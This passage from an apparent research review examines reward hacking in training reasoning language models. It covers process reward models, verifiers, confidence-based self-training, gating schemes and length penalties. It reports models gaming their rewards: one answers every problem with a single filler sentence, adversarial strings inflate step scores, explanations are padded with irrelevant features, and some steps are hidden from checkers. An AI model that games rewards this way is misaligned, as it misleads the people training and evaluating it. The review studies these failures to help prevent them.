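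In a further variant, Zhang trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred solution in a pair more probable relative to the other. Both solutions in each of the 4,426 pairs had correct answers, but only the preferred one passed the checks. The model reached 91.2%, too close to 91.0% to count as an improvement. The share of pairs it ranked correctly rose from 46% to 63%, but it learned the distinction only weakly, since its final training loss was 0.684, barely below the 0.693 of a model with no preference.

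### Other explanations for the gain

Zhang's explanation is that flawed steps build up under an outcome check and that VSI removes them before they spread. The arithmetic results don't show this buildup. Under the outcome check, 15.9% of correct-answer solutions failed the arithmetic check in round 1 and 15.3% failed it in round 5. Ding and colleagues saw the same flat pattern with an outcome check. Something else, such as a loss of variety, may have caused the stall, since solutions to the same problem became more alike under the outcome check than under VSI.

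Zhang reports that a growing share of the VSI model's solutions with correct answers passed all the checks, and treats this as evidence that reasoning improved. But the training data was selected using the same checks, so this share should rise whether the model learns sound reasoning or unsound reasoning that passes the checks.

The MATH-500 result is better evidence, because the model never trained on those problems. However, Zhang cut off every test answer at 2,048 tokens. *Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that what appears to be the same model scores 97.8% on MATH-500 when it has room to finish, using about 6,500 tokens per answer. Many of the failures behind the 45.5% baseline were therefore probably unfinished answers. A model that learned to finish sooner would score higher without reasoning any better. VSI might teach this, because its checks are more likely to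 flag a problem in a longer solution. Zhang reports no solution lengths that would show whether this happened.

Two missing comparisons would also help. Discarding a random third of the correct-answer solutions would test whether it matters which ones are removed. Running the loop with the step checks but without the answer key would test whether rules about steps could make up for missing labels, as CoDL's rules did. VSI's results don't show this because it has a known answer for every problem.

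Even a clean accuracy gain would be weak evidence about reward hacking, because models can answer well after training on scrambled or incorrect reasoning. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on synthetic word problems after scrambling the words in the first 10% of each solution's sentences. On problems with 15 operations, the hardest in the training range, these models answered 98.5% correctly, but none of their written solutions was valid. A model trained on intact solutions answered 98.8% correctly, and one trained to answer directly, 24.7%. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned for question answering on correct answers with incorrect reasoning also answered well.

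### Exact checks on synthetic problems

Synthetic problems allow much stricter checks, because the program that generates a problem also records which quantities each step should use. One problem from Puduppully and colleagues is to find how many organs a salt marsh has. The solution has to add the number of salivary glands per manatee to the number of ilea, a part of the intestine. The number of manatees per marsh equals the number of salivary glands per manatee, so a solution that adds the number of manatees by mistake still gets the right total. Recomputing the sum doesn't catch this mistake, but comparing the step with the problem's structure does.

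Errors of this kind were common on unfamiliar problems. A model trained only on valid solutions to problems with up to 15 operations correctly answered 2,376 of 4,096 problems with 23 operations. Of those correct answers, 750 (31.6%) came with invalid solutions. None of the 750 failed because of an arithmetic error, so VSI's arithmetic check would have found nothing to correct. About half followed the required format and had correct arithmetic but didn't match the problem, nearly always because a step used the wrong quantities. The checker couldn't read most of the others. The model had only 124 million parameters, and its arithmetic was modulo 23, which makes coincidences like the one with the manatees more likely than in ordinary arithmetic.

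Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, used an exact check of this type as a training reward. They combined it with the outcome check:

R = αR_out + (1 − α)R_pv

R_out is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, R_pv is the share of required steps that the solution gets right, and α sets the balance between them. With α at 0.2, a correct answer with no valid steps receives 0.2, while a solution that gets nine of ten steps right but ends with the wrong answer receives 0.72. Checking only the final answer would give them 1 and 0. The researchers also tried a strict version that rewards a correct answer only if every step is valid.

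The researchers trained models with 100 million parameters on problems with 11 to 14 operations and tested them on problems with 15 to 20. Step rewards raised the single-attempt success rate by 4 to 5%, counting only solutions in which the answer and every step were correct. Structural errors, such as missing or wrong dependencies, also became less common. They conclude that step rewards reduce reward hacking, and their evidence is more convincing than the rising pass rate in VSI. The test used the same kind of check as the reward, but that check covers the quantities, dependencies and values that make a solution valid, which leaves little room for sham reasoning to pass.

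Outside synthetic problems, formal proofs come closest to this kind of check. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, used Lean, a proof-checking program, to reward individual steps. If a proof fails, steps before the first error receive higher rewards than those after it. With 64 attempts per problem, this raised one prover's score from 56.7% to 59.2% on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, but left it at about 19% on the more advanced ProofNet. These results provide little evidence about reward hacking, because a complete Lean proof can't reach its conclusion through an invalid step. The outcome check already covers all the reasoning, so the step rewards only help the model locate errors in failed attempts.

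### Whether the rationale causes the answer

A rationale can be valid and still have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure this by cutting the rationale off early and making the model answer at once. If p_k is the probability of the model's final answer after the first k of T tokens, then the causal importance of reasoning is

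CIR = (1/T) Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, between a coin with bias p_k and one with bias p_T. If the model gives its answer a 90% chance from the first token onward, CIR is 0. If the chance stays at 10% for the first half of the rationale and is 90% from then on, CIR is about 0.27, using base-2 logarithms. The sham bus rationale would have a CIR near 0 if the model had already settled on 45. The rationale with two canceling errors could have a high CIR, since the model may well have needed those wrong steps to get its answer. CIR therefore complements a check on validity but can't replace one.

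Their second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader could get the answer from the rationale. They delete the answer from the rationale and ask another language model to work it out, once with the original question and once without. SR is 1 if the two answers agree. The test is lenient because a capable model can fill in missing steps.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 tasks, including geometry, matrix manipulation and small sudokus. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks that ended with low values of both, a model trained to answer directly did about as well, which suggests that the written reasoning contributed little to the answers.

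Producing a rationale that the model doesn't use isn't quite reward hacking. It does no harm if the supervisors only want correct answers. It becomes a problem when they rely on the rationale to check the model's work, and an outcome reward gives the model no reason to keep the rationale informative.

Two changes raised CIR and SR. The first, tested on eight tasks where both had been close to 0, was to train the model on 64 rationales from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. CIR ended at about 0.4 and SR at about 0.65, compared with about 0.05 and below 0.1 without the rationales. The second was to add CIR or SR to the reward, which didn't lower accuracy. An increase in the rewarded measure proves little, since the model was trained on it, but the other measure also tended to rise. Because a model could raise SR by copying the question into its rationale, the researchers also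 removed paraphrases of the question, and they still found an improvement.

Other studies disagree about how outcome rewards affect reasoning. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) found that outcome rewards raised the accuracy of models that work with images and text, but not the share of answers that were both correct and consistent with the reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) found that outcome rewards improved language models' performance even when an attempt counted as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. This improvement held however many attempts the model had. Yu and colleagues found that the effect varied greatly from task to task, which helps reconcile these results.

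### Right answers by wrong methods

Correct steps that actually produce the answer may still not be the reasoning that supervisors want. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) defines "solution hacking" as reaching a correct answer through a shortcut that replaces the step a problem is meant to test. For example, a model might guess a formula from a few cases, or recall a likely answer and check that it fits some of the conditions. Every step in such a solution can be valid, so checking each step may not expose the shortcut.

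Whether a solution counts as a shortcut depends on the purpose of the problem. In one example from Ren and colleagues, a model has to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model takes the sixth root, tests the odd numbers nearby, and finds six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it replaces the intended number theory with a search. But a whole number has only one prime factorization, so the search also proves that the answer is right. That would satisfy someone who wanted the factors but might not satisfy someone testing number theory, and no rule about valid steps can settle that disagreement.

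A panel of language models applied the definition to 3,528 solutions by eleven models to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. It classified between 8.2% and 44.1% of correct answers as hacks, depending on the model. The panel agreed with human experts on 75.4% of a separate sample, where it missed 39% of the hacks the experts had identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions.

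Ren and colleagues go too far in calling their figures lower bounds. They base this on misses outnumbering false alarms in that sample, but experts had labeled about 35% of it as hacks. With the same error rates, the panel would overcount hacks whenever their true share was below about 30%. The false-alarm rate clearly varies, since the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, but the lower figures in the range could still be too high.

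In another test, three strong models were told to avoid shortcuts and allowed to decline a problem. With the strictest instructions, the share of hacked solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts. The models were already trained, so the test doesn't show whether outcome rewards had taught them the shortcuts.

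### Flawed reasoning that still helps

Strict filters also have a drawback, because a model can learn from imperfect reasoning. When Ding and colleagues treated every correct answer with flawed reasoning as a failure, the model improved more slowly at first, though it ended up more accurate. On problems it could rarely solve, often its only correct answers came with flawed reasoning.

They used a softer penalty. A sound solution earns 1, a correct answer with flawed reasoning earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −1. The training algorithm, a version of GRPO, makes solutions more likely if they score above the average for their problem and less likely if they score below it. While wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, the average is negative, so training makes flawed solutions more likely. Once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers, the average is positive and flawed solutions become less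 likely. The penalty therefore adjusts to each problem, which VSI's all-or-nothing filter can't do. However, it depends on a trained model to find the flaws, so it loses the reliability of fixed rules.

Fan and colleagues go further and argue that even rationales with wrong answers are worth keeping. They fine-tuned a reasoning model on 1,000 of its own rationales, then repeated the training with only the 421 that reached the correct answer. Training on all 1,000 gave higher scores on two 2025 mathematics competitions, with 50.0% against 43.3% on AIME and 53.3% against 33.3% on HMMT. They suggest that failed attempts still teach useful habits, such as breaking a problem into parts and checking intermediate results.

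The evidence for this is thin. Each competition has 30 problems, so the differences are two problems on one and six on the other. On AIME, both versions scored much lower than the model before fine-tuning (73.3%). The full set was also more than twice as large, and its rationales varied far more in length, because filtering out wrong answers had removed many of the long attempts at hard problems. Comparing the 421 correct rationales with 421 chosen at random from the full set would at least separate the effect of wrong answers from the effect of having more data.

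## Scoring reasoning with learned or lenient judges

A fixed rule can check arithmetic such as 28 + 7, but not whether a paragraph of algebra supports the line that follows. For most reasoning, the available checks are a trained model that scores the steps, the confidence of the model that wrote them, or a program that accepts any step it can't parse. All three make mistakes, and self-training can teach a model to write reasoning that triggers those mistakes.

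### Process reward models

A *process reward model* (PRM) is a model trained to score each step of a rationale. For a question x and steps s₁ to sₙ, the score of step i is

rᵢ = PRM(x, s₁, …, sᵢ)

The meaning of this number depends on how developers trained the PRM. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested two open PRM families. Skywork's PRMs estimate the probability that the solution will succeed, while Qwen's PRM looks for the first wrong step.

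Reinforcement learning usually needs a single reward per solution, so the step scores have to be combined. The table shows four ways to do this for a solution whose steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8. The last column shows the reward after the model adds a filler sentence that scores 0.95.

| Rule | Score | Score with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Sum | 2.80 | 3.75 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.12 |
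| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.20 |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, sums process rewards over steps, which rewards every extra step that looks acceptable. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes summing as a main cause of PRM hacking and reports that taking the minimum of the later scores greatly reduces it. However, a model can also exploit the minimum.

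### Fluent steps with high scores

Tiwari and colleagues first edited existing solutions and measured how the scores of two 7-billion-parameter PRMs changed.

| Edit | Qwen, average change | Skywork, average change |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make them wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
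| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs were insensitive to changes of wording, as they should be. But Skywork's scores barely changed when the solution contained false assumptions, and neither PRM's scores changed much when the solution answered a different question. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that PRMs detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning. That conclusion is too strong for Qwen's PRM, which penalized two of the three corruptions heavily.

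They then searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On a small Skywork PRM, the best string raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95 on the eight solutions used in the search, and from 0.31 to 0.92 on eight new ones. These strings consisted mostly of formatting and connecting words like "Therefore" and "Thus". The same search had little effect on the larger Skywork PRM's scores and lowered the Qwen PRM's.

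Qwen's PRM resisted this attack but was still exploited during training. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the 2024 AIME with the PRM score as its only reward. With the small Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This answer gets a perfect score under the minimum rule because it contains no wrong step.

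To test how much of the gain in Skywork reward came from style, they rephrased the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained model, so style accounted for 43% of the gain. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but that doesn't mean the reasoning improved, since nearly all the answers were still wrong.

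The one-sentence answer is clearly reward hacking. The low accuracy is weaker evidence, because AIME problems are very hard for a model this small and there was no comparison run that used an outcome check.

### Verifiers compared with an exact oracle

The final answer was the only independent measure in these experiments. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (November 2026) uses a task where a program can also score the reasons.

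The task is to explain the decisions of a gate, a piece of software that allows or blocks actions by AI agents. Each request has ten features, including the tool, the user's role and the destination, and an ordered list of rules decides the outcome. A four-billion-parameter model receives the request, the rules and the decision, and writes a few sentences explaining the decision. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program (the *oracle*) can work out exactly which features settled each decision.

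A set of features is *sufficient* if fixing their values guarantees the decision, whatever the other features are. It is a *minimal* sufficient reason if no feature can be dropped. The true reward combines two numbers:

- Precision, P, is the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal reason.
- Recall, R, is the share of a minimal reason that the explanation cites, using whichever minimal reason it matches best.

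The reward is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, minus penalties for excess length or for stating the wrong decision. In one example, the gate blocked an intern's email, and the explanation cited eight features, including the only three that mattered. Precision was 0.375 and recall was 1, for a reward of 0.55.

The researchers then built seven flawed verifiers and trained the model against each for 150 steps, while the oracle scored every explanation in the background. *Selection error* is the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, so 0.5 is no better than choosing at random. The model's true score before this training was 0.731. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two runs.

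| Verifier | Flaw | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact oracle | none | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome only | ignores the reasons | 0.453 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | ignores irrelevant reasons | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | ignores irrelevant reasons | 0.193 | 0.692 |
| Noisy, 15% | misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Coarse | confuses related features | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 |
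| Outdated | lacks one of the gate's rules | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | a model reads off the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The model exploited one kind of leniency, the lack of any penalty for irrelevant reasons. Under the sufficiency verifier, the number of features it cited rose from about six to 7.5 in one run, and from five to 8.6 in the other. On requests from gates it hadn't trained on, the model from the first run received a score of 0.940 from the verifier but deserved 0.667, so about 29% of its reward was undeserved. The recall-only verifier inflated scores by the same proportion (0.974 against 0.692). The explanations got slightly shorter as this happened, so a limit on length wouldn't have caught it.

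The outcome-only verifier failed in a different way, by giving full marks to nearly every explanation because it stated the right decision. This left nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps.

The exact reward prevented padding by adding a precision term to the recall-only reward, so that padding lowered the reward. Training on the exact reward raised the true score to an average of 0.871, while training on recall alone lowered it to 0.692. The researchers recommend adding such a term to any reward of this kind. They didn't test whether further training could repair a model that had already learned to pad.

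A precision term also deters padding only when there is enough irrelevant material to cite. When there are few features, a model that cites nearly all of them loses little precision. In a test on five real access policies with three to ten features each, the padding model had the highest combined score of six models (0.779), though the differences among the six were within the margin of error.

The judge's good result is consistent with the PRM failures because the judge only had to recognize which features an explanation mentioned, and the exact formula computed the score. Recognizing features is much easier than deciding whether a step of mathematics is valid. The judge's result also comes from a single run.

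Noise did about as much damage as the sufficiency verifier, but it also caused about as much misranking as the recall-only one. Across all the runs, verifiers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage per unit of selection error as those that scored too low. The researchers therefore advise erring on the strict side. In ten further runs on a second implementation, the model trained on the sufficiency verifier always ended with a lower true score than one trained on the exact reward. The gap was 0.02 to 0.10, compared with an average of 0.22 in the original runs, so the size of the effect is not well supported, although its direction is.

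For written reasoning, the equivalent of a precision term is to reward only steps that make progress. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) uses a logic solver to identify steps that are valid, not true by definition, and not already implied by earlier steps. The sham bus rationale "40 + 5 = 45" would get no novelty reward under this rule, because it is true whatever happens on the bus. *StructReward* (2026) matches each step's result to a reference solution and credits each reference result only once, so repeating a result doesn't raise the score.

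### Steps that a check can't read

A program that checks ordinary prose will meet steps it can't parse. Zhang's Verified Self-Improvement passed any solution with no readable equations, but the model didn't exploit this. An agent trained with the verifier from *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, learned to exploit a similar weakness by filling its tool calls with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model acting as judge and led it to approve wrong results. Adding a check on style fixed the problem.

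Some judges are instructed to be lenient. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) prompts a mathematics judge to accept a solution if a suspected error is ambiguous. This avoids false accusations, but if acceptance earned a reward, the model being trained would benefit from writing vaguely.

A short calculation shows when hiding a step is profitable. Suppose a step earns v if the check confirms it, w if the check rejects it, and u if the check can't read it. If the step has a probability p of being valid, writing it clearly earns

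pv + (1 − p)w

on average, so obscurity pays whenever u is larger than this. With v = 1, w = −1 and u = 0, which looks neutral, obscurity pays for any step that is more likely wrong than right. Leaving unreadable steps out of an average has a similar effect, because it pays to hide any step that is less likely to be valid than the rest. The incentive disappears only if an unreadable step earns no more than a rejected one.

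Several recent systems follow this rule. *VideoVera* (2026), which trains models to reason about video, gives no credit for claims its parser can't read. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, gives a score of zero if the program doesn't build, some tests don't run, or grading takes too long.

Strict scoring can penalize correct work when the checker is at fault. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) translated 1,514 human-written steps into formal logic but could test only 1,305. A strict rule would deny credit to the other 14%, valid or not. In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026), a checker marked 62° wrong because the answer key said 62. The bug affected only 237 of 57,600 responses, but the same checker had supplied the rewards for some of the training.

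The best compromise is probably to withhold credit for an unreadable step without discarding the whole solution, and to tell the model in advance what format the checker can read. Supervisors should also record unreadable steps separately from wrong ones. *ABF-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for tracing blockchain transactions, does this with a third verdict, "indeterminate". *Aletheia* (2026) shows how a score can hide unreadable output when the categories are blurred. One of its code verifiers gave a readable verdict only 43% of the time but scored well on a measure that counted unreadable verdicts as ties.

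### Confidence in the reasoning

Without an answer key, a model can grade its own work, for example by majority vote, because confident answers tend to be right. In *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025) found that such answers often rest on wrong reasoning, even when they are correct. They tested this on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, where a lucky guess is easy.

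Their method, CORE-PO, also asks the model whether its reasoning is correct, and uses the probability it gives to "true" as the reasoning's confidence, C(r|x). It then multiplies this by the confidence in the answer given that reasoning:

C(r, a|x) = C(r|x) · C(a|x, r)

Suppose one rationale has confidence 0.6 and its answer 0.95, while another rationale and its answer both have 0.9. Multiplying each pair gives scores of 0.57 and 0.81, so the second solution ranks higher even though its answer is less confident. For each question, the model writes five solutions, and direct preference optimization trains it to prefer those with higher scores.

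The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy when it writes a single answer per question. The training did not include Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge (science) | GPQA | Hardest MATH problems | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 84.5% | 32.4% | 22.6% | 7.2% |
| Confidence in answers | 85.7% | 86.0% | 33.7% | 25.1% | 8.3% |
| CORE-PO | 86.8% | 87.5% | 35.5% | 24.6% | 18.8% |

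Except on the puzzle, the gains over answer confidence are small. On ARC-Challenge, the share of rationales that a stronger model judged correct rose from 79.2% to 81.5%, while the trained model's average confidence in its reasoning rose from 0.84 to 0.95. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 5 points to 13. The reasoning did improve, so this isn't reward hacking yet, but confidence, the proxy, rose much faster than the quality of the reasoning. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that overconfidence could reinforce wrong reasoning.

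Confidence worked better as a reward when combined with an answer key. Llama trained on ARC-Challenge and rewarded only for correct answers got 87.4% of answers right, but just 73.6% of its rationales were correct. It had learned to discuss every option at length, and often made mistakes about the incorrect ones. In one example, it correctly said that water freezes at 0°C but called 32°F the boiling point. Adding confidence in the reasoning to the reward raised the share of correct rationales to 81.9% and of correct answers to 88.3%.

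### VeriGate and the silent outcome check

A step scorer could also provide a training signal where an outcome check can't. GRPO compares each attempt at a problem with the average, so when every attempt is wrong, the model learns nothing from the outcome reward. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt at 45.6% of the competition-style problems in MATH before training, and at 39.9% after one pass through the data.

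VeriGate uses a PRM only on those problems. If at least one attempt is right and at least one is wrong, training is ordinary GRPO. If every attempt is wrong, each step j of attempt i receives the sum of its own score and all later ones:

cᵢⱼ = rᵢⱼ + rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ + … + rᵢₛ

where s is the last step. Training then makes a step more likely if its c is above the average for all steps of all attempts at that problem, and less likely if it is below. For a solution with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the sums are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1, so the first step gets credit for leading to a good second one.

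The table shows the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model after training on MATH. AMC is another high-school competition.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | 71.1% | 39.8% | 15.1% |
| Product of step scores | 31.2% | 14.2% | 3.6% |
| Product of step scores, only if all attempts fail | 71.0% | 39.6% | 25.3% |
| VeriGate's step credit on every problem | 67.7% | 34.0% | 7.2% |
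| VeriGate | 72.1% | 41.6% | 27.7% |

Most of the benefit came from the gate. Even the crude product of scores, which performed very badly when applied to every problem, worked with the gate. A fixed mixture of outcome and step rewards on every problem gave no consistent benefit.

VeriGate's advantage over the plain outcome check is modest. Average accuracy across six tests rose by 3.0 percentage points for this model and 1.6 for a larger one. Agrawal and colleagues report gains of about 20% and 12%, which are averages of the relative gains on each test. Part of the larger model's 12% comes from solving three AIME problems instead of two, which counts as a 50% improvement.

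When Agrawal and colleagues optimized the product of step scores directly, the PRM's score rose quickly while the share of correct answers stayed flat, the standard sign of reward hacking. With VeriGate, the PRM's score rose much less, and they describe the score and accuracy curves as more closely aligned. However, this test used only problems the model had consistently failed, and accuracy stayed near zero for every method. The curves show that VeriGate inflated the PRM's score less, but they provide little evidence that it solved more problems.

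A second PRM, which neither method had trained on, gives better evidence.

| Method | Training PRM | Second PRM | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct optimization | 0.508 | 0.033 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 1.6% |

Direct optimization had produced solutions that suited only one scorer, since they scored near zero on the second. Agrawal and colleagues also found that these hacked solutions tended to be longer, with more steps.

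VeriGate's formula may still encourage some of this, because adding a filler step that scores 0.9 raises the sum for every earlier step by 0.9. Agrawal and colleagues prove that shifting all the sums for a problem equally has no effect on training, but filler in one attempt doesn't shift the sums in the others. The PRM was also least accurate on hard problems, which are the only ones where VeriGate relies on it. The gate limits these problems because the outcome check replaces the PRM's scores as soon as one attempt succeeds.

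*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) supports using step scores to supplement an answer key. On 1,758 hard problems, step scores alone improved a model less than an answer key did. Combining the answer key with step credit for failed attempts gave the best accuracy, 52.1%, on the hardest problems in MATH-500.

### Adding step scores or gating them

VeriGate makes hard problems useful for training, but it does nothing about the bus solution with two canceling errors. That solution has the right answer, so it earns the full reward whenever another attempt fails. Removing it requires a different gate. *Posterior GRPO*, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes it, rewards the quality of reasoning about code only when the final program is correct. A soft version appears in *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical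 Reasoning* (2026), which multiplies the step reward by

g(Y) = η + (1 − η)Y

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With η at 0.25, a wrong answer keeps a quarter of its step credit.

| Design | Right answer, flawed steps | Wrong answer, mostly sound steps |
|---|---|---|
| Always add the step score | loses some step credit | keeps its step credit |
| Use it only if every attempt fails | full reward | step credit only if no attempt succeeds |
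| Use it only if the answer is right | loses some step credit | nothing |
| Soft gate | loses some step credit | keeps a quarter |

Always adding the step score makes sense when the check is close to exact, as in the synthetic problems where Zhang, Neubig and Yue rewarded each valid step. With a learned scorer, it lets convincing wrong solutions earn a reward. Restricting the scorer to solutions with correct answers is safer, because an empty template then earns nothing and the scorer can only change the ranking among those solutions. This is the better choice when the goal is sound reasoning. Using the scorer only when every attempt fails suits a model that is stuck on hard problems. The two restrictions apply to different solutions, so a training run could strictly check the steps behind correct answers and use a PRM that rewards progress when every attempt fails.

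Both gates need an answer key. A loop like CORE-PO's has none, so nothing outside the model limits how far its confidence can drift from the quality of its reasoning.

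## Limits on the length of reasoning

Length is the easiest feature of a rationale to constrain because a program can count tokens exactly in any subject, without a parser, judge or answer key. But pressure to be brief favors the sham rationale in the bus example, "40 + 5 = 45", which is shorter than the sound one. Shortening a rationale can also remove sentences that a supervisor needs to check the work. Developers mostly limit length to save time and money, and any effect on reward hacking is incidental.

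### Padding for the judge

Length limits counter one kind of reward hacking, in which a model pads its answers because the judge prefers long ones. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared 50 responses with longer versions that added no new facts, and three language-model judges tended to prefer the longer versions. The same judges nearly always preferred a complete answer to a truncated one, so they were responding to quality as well as length. Wang and colleagues describe a study in which process reward models also gave longer steps higher scores, even when the logic was the same.

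Models can learn to exploit this preference during training. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO doubled Qwen3-8B's average response on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A length-aware reward kept the average at 1,178 tokens while raising the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8, a gain roughly equal to GRPO's or larger. This is good evidence that most of the tokens GRPO added were padding.

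Correcting the judge before training is less reliable. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, describes how such corrections often failed once training began. The developers instead watched for longer outputs during training and recalibrated the judge whenever the model started to exploit it.

A blanket limit can also reinforce a bias, because some reward models already prefer short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to GSM8K problems. One model, based on DeBERTa, picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was the wordy one and 49.5% when it was the concise one. A newer model from AllenAI had the opposite bias, picking the correct solution 56.2% of the time when it was wordy and 81.2% when it was concise. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that fixing a single bias redirects training toward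 the others. It cites two corrections for length bias that more than doubled a reward model's errors on prompts where people prefer the longer response.

### Three ways to apply pressure

**A hard budget.** Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, cut off every output at L tokens before scoring it:

R = 1 if the first L tokens contain the correct answer, and 0 otherwise

With the budget L set at 4,000 tokens, a correct solution of 3,900 tokens gets a reward of 1 and one of 4,100 gets 0. A correct solution of 300 tokens also gets 1, so the budget gives no incentive to shorten solutions that already fit. Hou and colleagues tightened the budget in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000.

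**A target in the prompt.** Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, add an instruction like "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each question and penalize any difference from the target:

R = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − α·|target − length|

They set α to 0.0003. With a target of 1,000 tokens, a correct solution of 1,500 tokens gets a reward of 1 − 0.0003 × 500 = 0.85. A correct solution of 500 tokens gets the same reward, because the penalty applies in both directions. This rule can reward padding. If the target for the bus problem is 3,000 tokens, a sound 40-token solution gets 0.11, and adding 2,960 tokens of filler raises its reward to 1.

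A second version, L1-Max, treats the target as a ceiling. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns

0.5 + α·(target − length)

with the result kept between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 0.5 at the target, 0.8 if it is 1,000 tokens shorter and 0.2 if it is 1,000 tokens longer.

**A comparison with other attempts.** Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, compare each attempt with the others at the same question. If the shortest has n_min tokens and the longest n_max, an attempt of length n gets a length score of

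s = 0.5 − (n − n_min)/(n_max − n_min)

The reward for a correct answer is 1 + w·s, where w is a fixed weight. A wrong answer gets w·s if s is negative and 0 otherwise, so it can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short. Here are four attempts at one question, with w at 0.2:

| Length | Answer | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | wrong | 0.5 | 0 |
| 400 | correct | 0.25 | 1.05 |
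| 800 | correct | −0.25 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | wrong | −0.5 | −0.10 |

This penalty has no target length, so it keeps pushing the model toward shorter reasoning, however short the reasoning already is, as long as the attempts differ in length. It also applies when every attempt at a problem is wrong. The outcome check gives no signal in that case, so training on the problem only teaches the model to write less. Kimi Team and colleagues started the penalty only after an initial period of ordinary training.

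The hard budget acts like an infinite multiplier on outputs that are too long, while the other two rules use fixed penalties.

### Savings in tokens

The evidence on cost is strong. The table shows Hou and colleagues' results after all three stages, averaged over four sets of math problems.

| Model | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 10,355 | 3,574 | 56.8% | 57.4% |
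| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 5,914 | 3,370 | 65.7% | 63.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 8,763 | 4,494 | 85.6% | 82.4% |

When Hou and colleagues shortened the models' reasoning, only the first model, which had no previous reinforcement learning, became more accurate. The two that had already had it lost about three points each. The first model's improvement may therefore come entirely from the extra training rather than the shorter reasoning. DeepScaleR is the same model after reinforcement learning on a much larger set of problems, and that training alone had raised accuracy by 8.9 points and shortened the reasoning by 43%.

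The limit also applied only during training. After training with a 2,000-token budget, the first model still averaged 5,631 tokens on AIME problems. Hou and colleagues see this as a good sign, since the model can still reason at length on hard problems. But it also means a training budget doesn't guarantee short reasoning when the model is used.

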